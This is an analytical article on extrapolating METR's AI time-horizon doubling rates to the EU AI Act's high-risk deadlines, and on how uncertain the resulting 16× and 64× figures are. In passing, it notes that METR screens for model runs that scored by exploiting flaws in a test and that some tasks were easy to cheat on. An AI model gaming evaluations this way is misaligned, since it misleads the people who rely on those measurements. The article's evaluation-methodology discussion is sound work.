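# Projecting exponential AI progress to regulatory deadlines: the 16× and 64× capability gaps

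## Where do the figures 16× and 64× come from?

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the companies and public bodies that build, sell or use artificial intelligence. Its heaviest duties start in two batches, on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, which are sixteen and twenty-four months after August 2026. If AI capability doubles every four months, it will double four times by the first date and six times by the second. AI would then be 16 times (2⁴) as capable as in August 2026 when the first batch starts, and 64 times (2⁶) as capable when the second does.

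This is a calculation anyone can make with a calendar. In general form:

growth factor = 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time in months)

The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double, and the growth factor is how many times larger the quantity is at the end of a period than at its start. The number of months elapsed is set by law and easy to check. The doubling time is less certain, because researchers estimate it by fitting a trend to existing AI models, and carrying that trend forward to 2028 is an extrapolation beyond the data. The paragraph above also doesn't specify which quantity "capability" refers to. The usual choice is the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR.

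### The law and its dates

The AI Act, officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties become binding on later dates, called application dates. The duties are heavier for riskier systems. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk AI systems come next and carry the fullest duties. Most other systems carry few duties or none. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, which can perform many kinds of tasks and which developers can build into many systems.

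Under the Act, a system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applicants' CVs, scoring exams or assessing loan applicants. It can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. Annex I lists the relevant product laws, which cover things like medical devices and toys. Neither route depends on how capable the system is, so a CV sorter that runs on an old statistical model faces the same rules as one that runs on the newest language model. A growth factor set beside these dates therefore doesn't show which systems will be high-risk.

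Articles 8 to 15 of the Act contain the core requirements. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, has to:

- manage the system's risks throughout its life
- examine the training data for bias
- write technical documentation and have the system keep logs
- tell the organisations that use the system what it can and cannot do
- design it so that a human can oversee it
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

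The provider must also have a quality management system, put the AI system through a conformity assessment before selling it, and keep monitoring it afterwards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a European technical standard written for the purpose, is legally presumed to comply.

These duties should have started earlier. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them, mainly because the standards and the national authorities were late. The usual name for this amending law is the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), puts the two delays at sixteen and twelve months:

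| High-risk rules | Old application date | New application date | Length of delay | Time from 2 August 2026 | Growth factor if capability doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III (uses) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months | 16 months | 16× |
| Annex I (products) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months | 24 months | 64× |

The Omnibus postponed the Annex III rules by sixteen months from August 2026, so the postponement accounts for all of the 16×. The Annex I rules were already due to start a year after August 2026, and the Omnibus postponed them by another twelve months, which makes twenty-four in total. The old timetable therefore already allowed for three doublings, or 8×, before the Annex I rules applied. The postponement added three more doublings, another factor of eight, which brings the total to 64×.

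The figures also depend on the starting date. August 2026 is a natural choice because most of the rest of the Act began to apply then, and the Annex III rules would have too. Four months have passed since, and counting from early December 2026 instead leaves about twelve and twenty months until the two deadlines, which gives 8× and 32×.

Nor is Europe without AI rules in the meantime. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service last updated in October 2026, shows that most of the Act already applies:

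- **2 February 2025:** the first eight bans started to apply.
- **2 August 2025:** the chapter on general-purpose AI models followed, along with most of the provisions on governance and penalties.
- **2 August 2026:** most of the remaining rules took effect, and enforcement began.
- **2 December 2026:** the ninth ban took effect, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Providers of older generative systems also had until that day to start marking their output as artificial.

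So legal duties already apply to frontier AI models, whose progress the doubling time describes. The rules for particular uses and products do not yet apply.

The high-risk rules will apply to some systems later than the table suggests. If a high-risk system is on the market before its application date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Until then, the provider may keep selling new units of the same model without meeting them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. That is 48 months, or twelve doublings, after August 2026, so the formula gives 4,096×. It is hard to attach much meaning to that figure, which rests on the same assumption as the 16×.

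### How METR measures a time horizon

METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models independently of the companies that make them. Its time horizon for a model is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with a stated probability. The probability is 50% unless METR says otherwise, and METR also publishes horizons at 80%. It does not claim to measure capability in general.

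*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to complete tasks from those fields as quickly as they can. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. The length of a task is the average time of the people who succeeded, calculated as a geometric mean so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates, which is common for the longest tasks. Of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 take a human eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on only five of those.

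Next, METR runs the AI model six times on each of the same tasks, using software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got its score by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR then has a human completion time and an AI success rate for each task.

Models tend to succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, a logistic curve, to the results. With task length on a logarithmic scale, one can write it as

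p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and the fit supplies h and k. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number k says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes off the same curve. If k were 1, for instance, it would be a quarter of the 50% horizon. This is why a lead author of the method, writing for METR (2026), warns against treating the two as fully independent measurements.

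For example, *Time Horizon 1.1* estimates that o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, has a 50% horizon of 121 minutes, with a wide uncertainty interval of 74 to 201 minutes. This means the fitted curve gives o3 an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled human about two hours.

To find the doubling time, METR measures the horizons of many models and plots each one against the model's release date. On a logarithmic scale, steady doubling is a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time. For models released since 2023, METR found a doubling time of 131 days, a little over four months, though other choices of data and period give about three to seven months. Reports sometimes confuse these figures. Newsroom America, in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), attributes the four-month figure to METR's original plot, but that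 plot, from March 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months.

### What a time horizon is not

A time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can manage, using human working time as the unit. A two-hour horizon means that the AI can manage tasks that take a person two hours, not that it can work alone for two hours before it goes wrong. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model might finish a "two-hour" task in a fraction of that time.

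The 50% is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task at the horizon can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it first estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes and later raised to 3 hours 34 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again does not help a user whose task is in the second group.

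The people METR times are new to each task, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knows the project would often be much faster. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, which involve other people and goals that no program can score. So an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do a professional's full day of work. The horizon applies to software and closely related work, and the lead author's note for METR reports that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

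METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In the same note, the author says they have no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5, but defends the trend. An error of a factor of two on one model matters much less when the horizons on the plot range from seconds to hours.

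By 2026, the strongest models were also reaching the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. This is a problem for the calculation, because its baseline is August 2026. Unless that baseline is known, multiplying it by 16 can't tell us how long a task the AI of December 2027 should manage.

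METR has since tried to extend the scale. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, adds tasks that would take humans far longer and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did less well at work that needs judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

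## How sensitive is the calculation to its inputs?

The 16× and 64× figures come from the formula 2^(t/d), where t is the number of months elapsed and d is the doubling time in months. Over 24 months, a doubling time of four months gives six doublings, or 64×, while METR's original doubling time of seven months gives 3.43 doublings, or 10.8×. The second result is about six times smaller, even though seven months is less than twice as long as four, because the doubling time is in the exponent.

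The formula can also be rearranged as d = t ÷ log₂(growth factor) to check other people's claims. In January 2026, one of the method's lead authors wrote for METR that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper. Sixfold growth is 2.58 doublings, so each took about 3.5 months. If the true growth was fivefold, the doubling time would be 3.9 months. Both estimates cover only nine months, which is a short period for estimating a trend.

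### Which doubling time?

The table applies the formula to METR's published doubling times, from slowest to fastest. Where METR gives a doubling time in days, the table converts it to months of about 30.4 days (365.25 / 12).

| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 16 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019, as METR rounds it | 7 months | 4.9× | 11× |
| Models since 2023, old task set | 165.3 days (5.4 months) | 7.7× | 21× |
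| Models since 2023, new task set, slow end of the confidence interval | 161 days (5.3 months) | 8.1× | 23× |
| Models since 2023, new task set | 130.8 days (4.3 months) | 13× | 48× |
| The round figure behind 16× and 64× | 4 months | 16× | 64× |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 22× | 102× |
| Models since 2023, new task set, fast end of the confidence interval | 107 days (3.5 months) | 23× | 114× |
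| Models since 2024, new task set | 88.6 days (2.9 months) | 45× | 303× |

The estimates for the Annex I date run from 11× to 303×, and most of that spread comes from which years are included in the fit. Progress on METR's tasks has been faster in recent years, so a line fitted from 2019 is shallower than one fitted from 2024. Someone who expects the recent pace to continue should prefer the later start, but it leaves fewer models to fit the line to. METR's first report mentioned a possible speed-up to one doubling every three to five months, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that this was based on only six data points.

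Estimates for single years are even less reliable. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong in August, put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025 up to that point, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Over 24 months, those doubling times give increases of 43×, 15× and 11×. A few months later, METR's own fit for models since 2024, which used the same older tasks but included models up to late 2025, gave a doubling time of 109 days, shorter than either single-year estimate.

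Even rounding the doubling time changes the result a little. METR gives its long-run doubling time as "196 days (7 months)", but 196 days is about six and a half months. The projected growth over 24 months is 13× with 196 days and 11× with 7 months.

The four-month doubling time is a rounded number. The closest published estimate seems to be one that METR showed on 20 February 2026, after adding two new models. A personal log of AI milestones, *AGI Progress Journal*, recorded it as 122.6 days, with an interval from 99.6 to 149.1. That would give 15.7× and 62×, very close to the headline figures. But less than two weeks later, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the newest models' horizons by up to 20%.

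A forecast from early 2026 shows how much the result depends on this choice. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest at the time, about five hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She raised her median guess to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster, and put her 80th percentile at about 40 hours.

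The formula reproduces Cotra's starting point. Opus 4.5 was released in late November 2025, about 13 months before the end of 2026. Over that period, a five-hour time horizon grows to 18 hours if it doubles every seven months. If it doubles every four months, it grows to 48 hours, which is above her 80th percentile. Within weeks of the forecast, METR estimated the horizon of the next model, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Cotra doesn't take that estimate literally, since its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but by March she already thought her forecast was much too conservative.

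### How a new set of tasks shortened the doubling time

The table's two rows for models since 2023 differ because METR revised its tasks in the January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or estimated length of another 53, mostly to fix tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. The set grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR also moved its tests to different software, which had a relatively small effect on the results.

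On the new tasks, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The models were mostly the same, but their estimates changed. The estimates for two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, both from 2025, rose by 55% and 11%. These changes made the trend line steeper, which shortened the doubling time.

METR described progress under the new estimate as 20% more rapid. More precisely, the doubling time got about 21% shorter, so doublings came about 26% more often. This difference compounds, so an update to a test raised the projected growth factor for the 24 months to August 2028 from 21× to 48×.

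METR considers the new tasks an improvement overall, and they include more of the long tasks needed to measure recent models, which the old set badly lacked. But METR also thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two sets would measure slightly different trends. METR had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, and another reasonable selection could presumably have changed the doubling time again.

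The new estimate falls just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly resampling its tasks and the models' attempts at them, to see how much the estimate would vary with a fresh set of tasks. The old and new task sets overlap heavily, so their estimates should agree more closely than estimates from two fresh sets would. The interval also leaves out uncertainty about the starting year and the shape of the curve, so the 107 and 161 days in the table are not real outer limits.

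The weakest part of the new set is still its longest tasks. It has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, up from 14, but humans were timed on only five of them, down from six. METR researcher Tom Cunningham has pointed out that if the estimated lengths of the others are systematically too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

### Which measurement errors matter

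Many errors in the time horizons do not affect the growth factor, because they multiply every horizon by the same amount. Suppose three models come out four months apart and have horizons of one, two and four hours. If the people METR timed were unusually slow, and every task really takes half as long, then the true horizons are 30 minutes, one hour and two hours, but the doubling time is still four months. On METR's logarithmic plot, an error of this kind moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

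In late November 2026, ErnestScribbler tested this by reanalyzing METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR treats human times as exactly known, even when they are estimates, and leaves out failed human attempts. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The horizons themselves were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical, by as much as individuals differ from each other, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a four-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress. Such a shift would change the date on which AI reaches, say, a 100-hour horizon, but not the factor by which the horizon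 grows between two dates.

ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias without more data from METR. If stronger experts tended to do the harder tasks, METR's times for those tasks are shorter than a typical expert would need. METR would then have underrated the newest models compared with older ones, because the newest models' horizons depend on the hardest tasks, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate.

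Other errors of this kind, which affect new models more than old ones, have the opposite effect. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) examined the effect of random noise in the task lengths. By its analysis, 80% of the estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true one. The most extreme values in noisy measurements tend to be exaggerated, so the tasks that look longest are probably somewhat shorter than they seem, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR roughly guessed that correcting for this would lower those horizons by around 30%, but it couldn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

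Two models are enough for a rough estimate of the effect. In Time Horizon 1.1, the first version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Opus 4.5 has one of 320 minutes, which is 6.5 doublings apart. Cutting 320 minutes by 30% gives 224, exactly six doublings above 3.5. With six doublings in the same period instead of 6.5, each takes about 9% longer, which would reduce the 64× gap to 46×. A 60% cut would lengthen the doubling time by a quarter and reduce the gap to about 28×. A trend line fitted to all the models would change less if only the last few were wrong.

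A single group of tasks can affect a model's estimated horizon as much as noise does. When METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks it had done very well on. The horizons of most other models changed by only 5% to 10%.

Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the same 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes a human. Difficulty rises steadily with length over most of the range but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes, so a slightly better model in that region can get a much longer horizon. GPT-4 and other models from the first part of the post-2023 trend fall in that region, which may partly explain why a change of tasks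 could cut GPT-4's estimate by more than half. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they object to treating a jump from three to 30 minutes as equal to one from 30 minutes to five hours just because both are tenfold.

### Small changes to the doubling time

Even if the doubling time is accurate to within 10%, the growth factor is much less certain. If the doubling time is 4.4 months instead of 4, 24 months contain 5.45 doublings instead of 6, and the growth factor falls from 64× to about 44×. If it is 3.6 months, the factor rises to about 102×. Over 16 months, the same changes give about 12× and 22× instead of 16×.

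As a rule of thumb, each 1% added to the doubling time lowers the 24-month figure by about 4% and the 16-month figure by a little under 3%. An error in the doubling time matters more over periods that contain more doublings. The 4,096× figure for high-risk systems that public authorities already use assumes twelve doublings, and a 10% longer doubling time cuts it by more than half, to about 1,900×.

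The uncertainty is also lopsided, so "expected growth" can refer to different numbers derived from the same beliefs. If doubling times of three, four and seven months are equally likely, the growth factors over 24 months are 256×, 64× and 10.8×. The median is 64×, but the mean is about 110× because the fastest case contributes more than three quarters of the total. Averaging the doubling times first gives 4.67 months and a growth factor of 35×. The median is the safest of these to quote because the same case is in the middle whether one ranks the doubling times or the growth factors.

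### If the doubling time itself changes

So far every doubling has taken as long as the one before. Let the first take d months and each later one take r times as long as its predecessor. Then n doublings take

d × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

months in total, and setting this equal to t gives n.

If d is four months and r is 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on. This gives 8.7 doublings in 24 months, or growth of about 415×. If each doubling instead takes 10% more time than the last, there are only 4.9 doublings in 24 months, or growth of about 30.5×. The effect is smaller over 16 months, where growth is 29× in the first case and 12× in the second.

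In the accelerating version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. With these numbers, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the formula gives infinite growth by December 2029. No real quantity will grow infinitely, so a steady 10% shortening can describe a limited period at most.

Past data don't show which growth pattern is correct. The LessWrong post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data, and all four described the past almost equally well but gave very different forecasts. One had a constant doubling time, estimated at 4.3 months with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1, which would mean growth of 26× to 90× over 24 months. Two others allowed growth to accelerate, and the fourth levelled off.

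The choice of growth curve determines whether the average forecast for a model with a one-month horizon falls before or after the two legal deadlines. With a constant doubling time, the forecast is September 2028, a month after the Annex I date. On the more strongly accelerating curve, it is November 2027, a month before the Annex III date. On the curve that levels off, AI almost never reaches a one-month horizon. METR suggested in a reply that data going back to 2019 would favour constant or slightly accelerating growth. The author added those data, and the curves still fitted about equally well.

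Longer forecasts can depend mostly on how much harder or easier each doubling is assumed to be than the last. The AI Futures timelines model, which forecasts when AI will be able to automate coding, has a setting for this assumption. According to METR, changing that setting can move the forecast anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data for choosing its value.

### The start date

The choice of starting point affects the result as much as the doubling time does. August 2026 suits a question about the postponement. To measure how far AI will have moved since the EU settled the Act's original text, a better starting point is August 2024, when the Act entered into force. The gaps are then 40 and 48 months.

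| Counting from | Months to December 2027 and August 2028 | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if capability doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 40 and 48 | 1,024× and 4,096× | 52.5× and 116× |
| August 2026 | 16 and 24 | 16× and 64× | 4.9× and 11× |
| December 2026 | 12 and 20 | 8× and 32× | 3.3× and 7.2× |

Moving the start back by two years adds six doublings at the four-month rate, so both figures in that column become 64 times larger. It also widens the gap between the four-month and seven-month projections. For August 2028, the four-month figure is about six times the seven-month one with an August 2026 start, and about 35 times with an August 2024 start.

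If the calculation starts earlier, less of the result is a forecast. Of the 48 months beginning in August 2024, half had passed by August 2026, and measured growth is preferable to a formula for that half. However, METR has difficulty measuring time horizons above 16 hours, which makes the most recent growth harder to measure.

Even a one-month shift in the start date changes the growth factor by 19% at a four-month doubling time and by 10% at seven months. In practice, the best available horizon stays flat until a better model comes out and then jumps. By Cotra's figures, it rose from about five hours to about 12 when Opus 4.6 came out, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Smooth growth at a four-month doubling time would have raised it to less than eight hours in that period. A projection based on the best model just before that release would start from a horizon 2.4 times shorter than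 one based on the best model just after it, even though both would start in early 2026.

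## What would "16 times more capable" mean?

In the most literal reading, "16 times more capable" means having a time horizon 16 times as long. The longest horizon that METR could measure reliably with its old tasks is about 16 hours. If the best model had a 16-hour horizon in August 2026 and horizons double every four months, the best model of December 2027 will have a horizon of 256 hours, a little over six 40-hour weeks of expert work. In August 2028 the horizon will be 1,024 hours, about half a working year.

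The true starting point may be higher. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Starting from 40 hours in early December 2026, a four-month doubling time gives 320 hours by the first deadline and 1,280 by the second. Both figures are only a quarter higher than those projected from 16 hours in August, because 16 hours would have grown to 32 by December.

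All these horizons are for a 50% success rate, so the AI would fail half of its six-week projects. Few employers would accept that. On METR's curve, the 80% horizon equals h × 0.25^(1/k), where h is the 50% horizon and k is the steepness. If k is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours, and 64× growth raises that to 256 hours, or about six weeks of work. AI would therefore reach 80% success on six-week projects in August 2028, two doublings (eight months) after reaching 50% in December 2027. If k is 0.6, success declines more gradually with task length, the 80% horizon is only a tenth of the 50% horizon, and the delay is about 13 months.

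The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a much higher 80% figure of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026. This figure is reconstructed from a different index of AI performance, not measured by METR, and Naam presents it as an example of how far such estimates are from real work.

| Starting horizon, August or September 2026 | After 16× growth | After 64× growth |
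|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% | 256 hours (6.4 weeks) | 1,024 hours (26 weeks) |
| 4 hours at 80% (same model, k = 1) | 64 hours (1.6 weeks) | 256 hours (6.4 weeks) |
| 1.6 hours at 80% (same model, k = 0.6) | 26 hours | 102 hours (2.5 weeks) |
| 26.7 hours at 80% (Naam's reconstruction) | 427 hours (11 weeks) | 1,709 hours (43 weeks) |

At a 99% success rate and k = 1, the same 16-hour model could manage only ten-minute tasks, and 64× growth would raise that to about ten hours. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. One percent of its 228 tasks is only about two, so a couple of faulty tasks could decide the result.

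### Why a longer horizon is not a multiple of capability

"16 times more capable" makes sense only if capability has a ratio scale, which is a scale with a true zero. Task length has one, so a 32-hour task is twice as long as a 16-hour task, but an AI that can do it isn't necessarily twice as capable. An ordinal scale only ranks things, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal steps are equal amounts, so going from 1°C to 2°C is the same warming as going from 2°C to 3°C. But 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is just the point where water freezes. Temperatures on the Kelvin scale can be compared this way because its zero is a true zero.

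Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, a forum essay from August, that no such scale exists for AI. The essay separates two steps that people tend to treat as one. The first goes from a test score to what the test measures, such as skill at answering maths questions. The second goes from there to what people care about, such as being good at maths. Both steps can be quite imprecise and still preserve a ranking. If one student gets 6 out of 10 and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths. But we couldn't conclude that the first is 50% better, even though 6 is 50% more than 4, unless both steps were almost exact. They nearly are for sprinting, where someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional.

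Lewis also uses football as an example. The best players are ahead of typical professionals by orders of magnitude when measured by championships or lifetime earnings, but Zinedine Zidane didn't run ten times faster or kick the ball ten times harder. Speed and earnings both have a true zero, yet how many times better Zidane was depends heavily on which one you measure.

Games provide a proper ratio scale, but only for winning. The Elo ratings used in chess come from a model in which each player has a strength, and doubling that strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. One can apply this to AI by treating a benchmark (a standard test) as the opponent and each question as a game. An AI model that gets half the questions right has odds of 1 to 1, while one that gets a third right has odds of 1 to 2, so the first is twice as strong. The best chess programs never lose to a human,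 but Lewis doubts that this makes them infinitely better at chess. They win partly by avoiding clear mistakes, which is one part of playing well.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Its formula is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a score between 0 and 100%. With α at 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is one unit below, which puts them three units apart. The three comes from the choice of curve. Lewis points out that other curves can fit the data as well and would space the models differently. The zero is arbitrary too. Epoch first scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and later at 150, because it had changed the scale.

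A more serious problem is that people design benchmarks to tell current models apart. If each new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability than the last, scores could rise at a steady rate even as AI progress slows. Epoch's method can separate these two effects only by assuming that every benchmark has the same shape of curve. Without that assumption, the data support little more than a ranking. Lewis suggests that the 2024 speed-up, which appears in both ECI and time horizons, might be a shared artefact of this kind. That would affect the headline figures, because the four-month doubling time relies on the recent, faster part of the trend.

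Recent progress looks like a fairly straight line on ECI and an exponential curve on METR's plot, but Lewis considers these essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. For example, GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 and a time horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166, and its reported time horizon is about 40 hours. ECI therefore rose 16 points while the time horizon grew 11-fold, or about 4.6 points per doubling. At that rate, the 64× increase projected for August 2028 corresponds to a rise of roughly 28 points, from 166 to 194. This conversion is crude because it relies on two models whose horizons were measured on different sets of tasks, but the 64× increase and the 28-point rise would describe the same AI.

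Lewis also argues against treating the horizon itself as capability. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress in history up to Opus 4.5. The arithmetic is right, since the horizon went from about five hours to about 12, but the same is true of anything that more than doubles. A town that grows from 5,000 people to 12,000 has gained more people than in its whole earlier history, and nobody finds this absurd. The argument persuades only someone who already thinks Opus 4.6 was a modest step. Lewis has a stronger point in asking why capability should be measured in hours of human work rather than points on an index.

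### Does task length track difficulty?

One reason to measure tasks in hours is to compare tests that otherwise couldn't be compared. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of two question-and-answer benchmarks, MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam. The second is harder, but it is difficult to say by how much. Benchmark scores also can't exceed 100%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the leading score rose from 13.4% to 44.7%, a factor of 3.3, and another rise by the same factor would take it to 149%. METR avoids both problems by putting easy and hard tasks on a single scale of human time, which has no upper limit.

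This works only if longer tasks are harder for AI in a regular way. Nguyen and Fithian tested that in October 2026, using METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 AI models. Their starting point was a version of METR's method in which all AIs share the same slope:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(t)

Here α is the AI's ability, t is the human time for the task, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The log-odds are zero when the chance of success is one half, so the 50% horizon h satisfies log₂(h) = α/β. The formula therefore makes every doubling of the horizon take the same gain in ability, β, whether the AI goes from one minute to two or from 100 hours to 200.

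Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve, f(log₂(t)), which can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others but can't fall. All 26 AIs share this curve, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI. In their fuller model, each task has its own hidden difficulty, which is the curve's value plus one adjustment for the task's family (a group of similar tasks) and another for the task itself. Two tasks of the same length can therefore differ in difficulty. The model also accounts for how an AI's repeated attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together.

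To check whether the extra flexibility helped, they repeatedly fitted the models to four fifths of the data and predicted the rest. The new models predicted better overall. Their curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat.

This means the same multiplier can reflect different gains in ability. An AI whose horizon grows from two minutes to 32 has improved by 16×, and so has one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to eight hours. But the second AI needs a much larger gain in ability, because the first crosses the flat stretch, where a small gain adds a lot of minutes. For this reason, some early doublings in METR's trend, around the time of GPT-4, required only small gains in ability.

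The projection to 2028 starts well above 30 minutes, where the curve looks regular again. However, METR (2026) had few tasks of eight hours or more, so it provides little evidence about the range from 16 to 1,024 hours. The curve could have another flat stretch there, in which case a 16-fold increase would take less improvement than past ones, or it could equally get steeper.

Nguyen and Fithian leave the exponential growth itself unchallenged. Their model doesn't use release dates at all.

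### METR's update of November 2026

In March 2026, Cotra called METR's old benchmark nearly saturated, meaning that the best models were close to its maximum. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the older task set, counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon significantly. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning work, which AI companies train their models to do anyway.

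Kinniment and colleagues published METR's response on 20 November 2026. It covers publicly available models and focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research. With the longer tasks added, horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If a 40-hour horizon grows at that rate from early December, it will reach about 400 hours by the first deadline and 1,900 hours, or nearly a full working year, by the second.

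Besides designing AI evaluations, the models had to grade philosophical arguments, which a program can't easily score, and they did worse than people. Newsroom America, summarising coverage in MIT Technology Review, links this weakness to how companies train AI. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewarded for success, works well for coding and maths because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

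The 3.6-month doubling time describes one kind of work, and METR has no comparable doubling time for judgment. If none of the AI-designed evaluations was useful in 2026, multiplying that success rate by 16 still gives zero. AI may get much better at designing evaluations by 2028, but the trend in time horizons can't show by how much.

The update's title also says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and one obvious reason is how much expert work it takes to time people on long tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR typically had about four people attempt each task. Doing the same for a 256-hour task would take 1,024 hours of expert work, assuming everyone takes the average time. For a 1,024-hour task, four experts would each have to work half a year. Even if they all started on the same day, the AI's horizon would have doubled one and a half times before they finished.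 METR will probably have to estimate how long most long tasks take instead of timing people on them. If horizons do reach half a working year by August 2028, that will be hard to confirm.

### Horizons on real work

Automatically scored tests leave out much of what people do in their jobs, so Epoch AI tested AI on its own staff's work. In February, one of its researchers tried to automate his job, and the AI failed every task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report a larger test from October in *We tried to automate Epoch*, using tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the AI's work by the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the AI.

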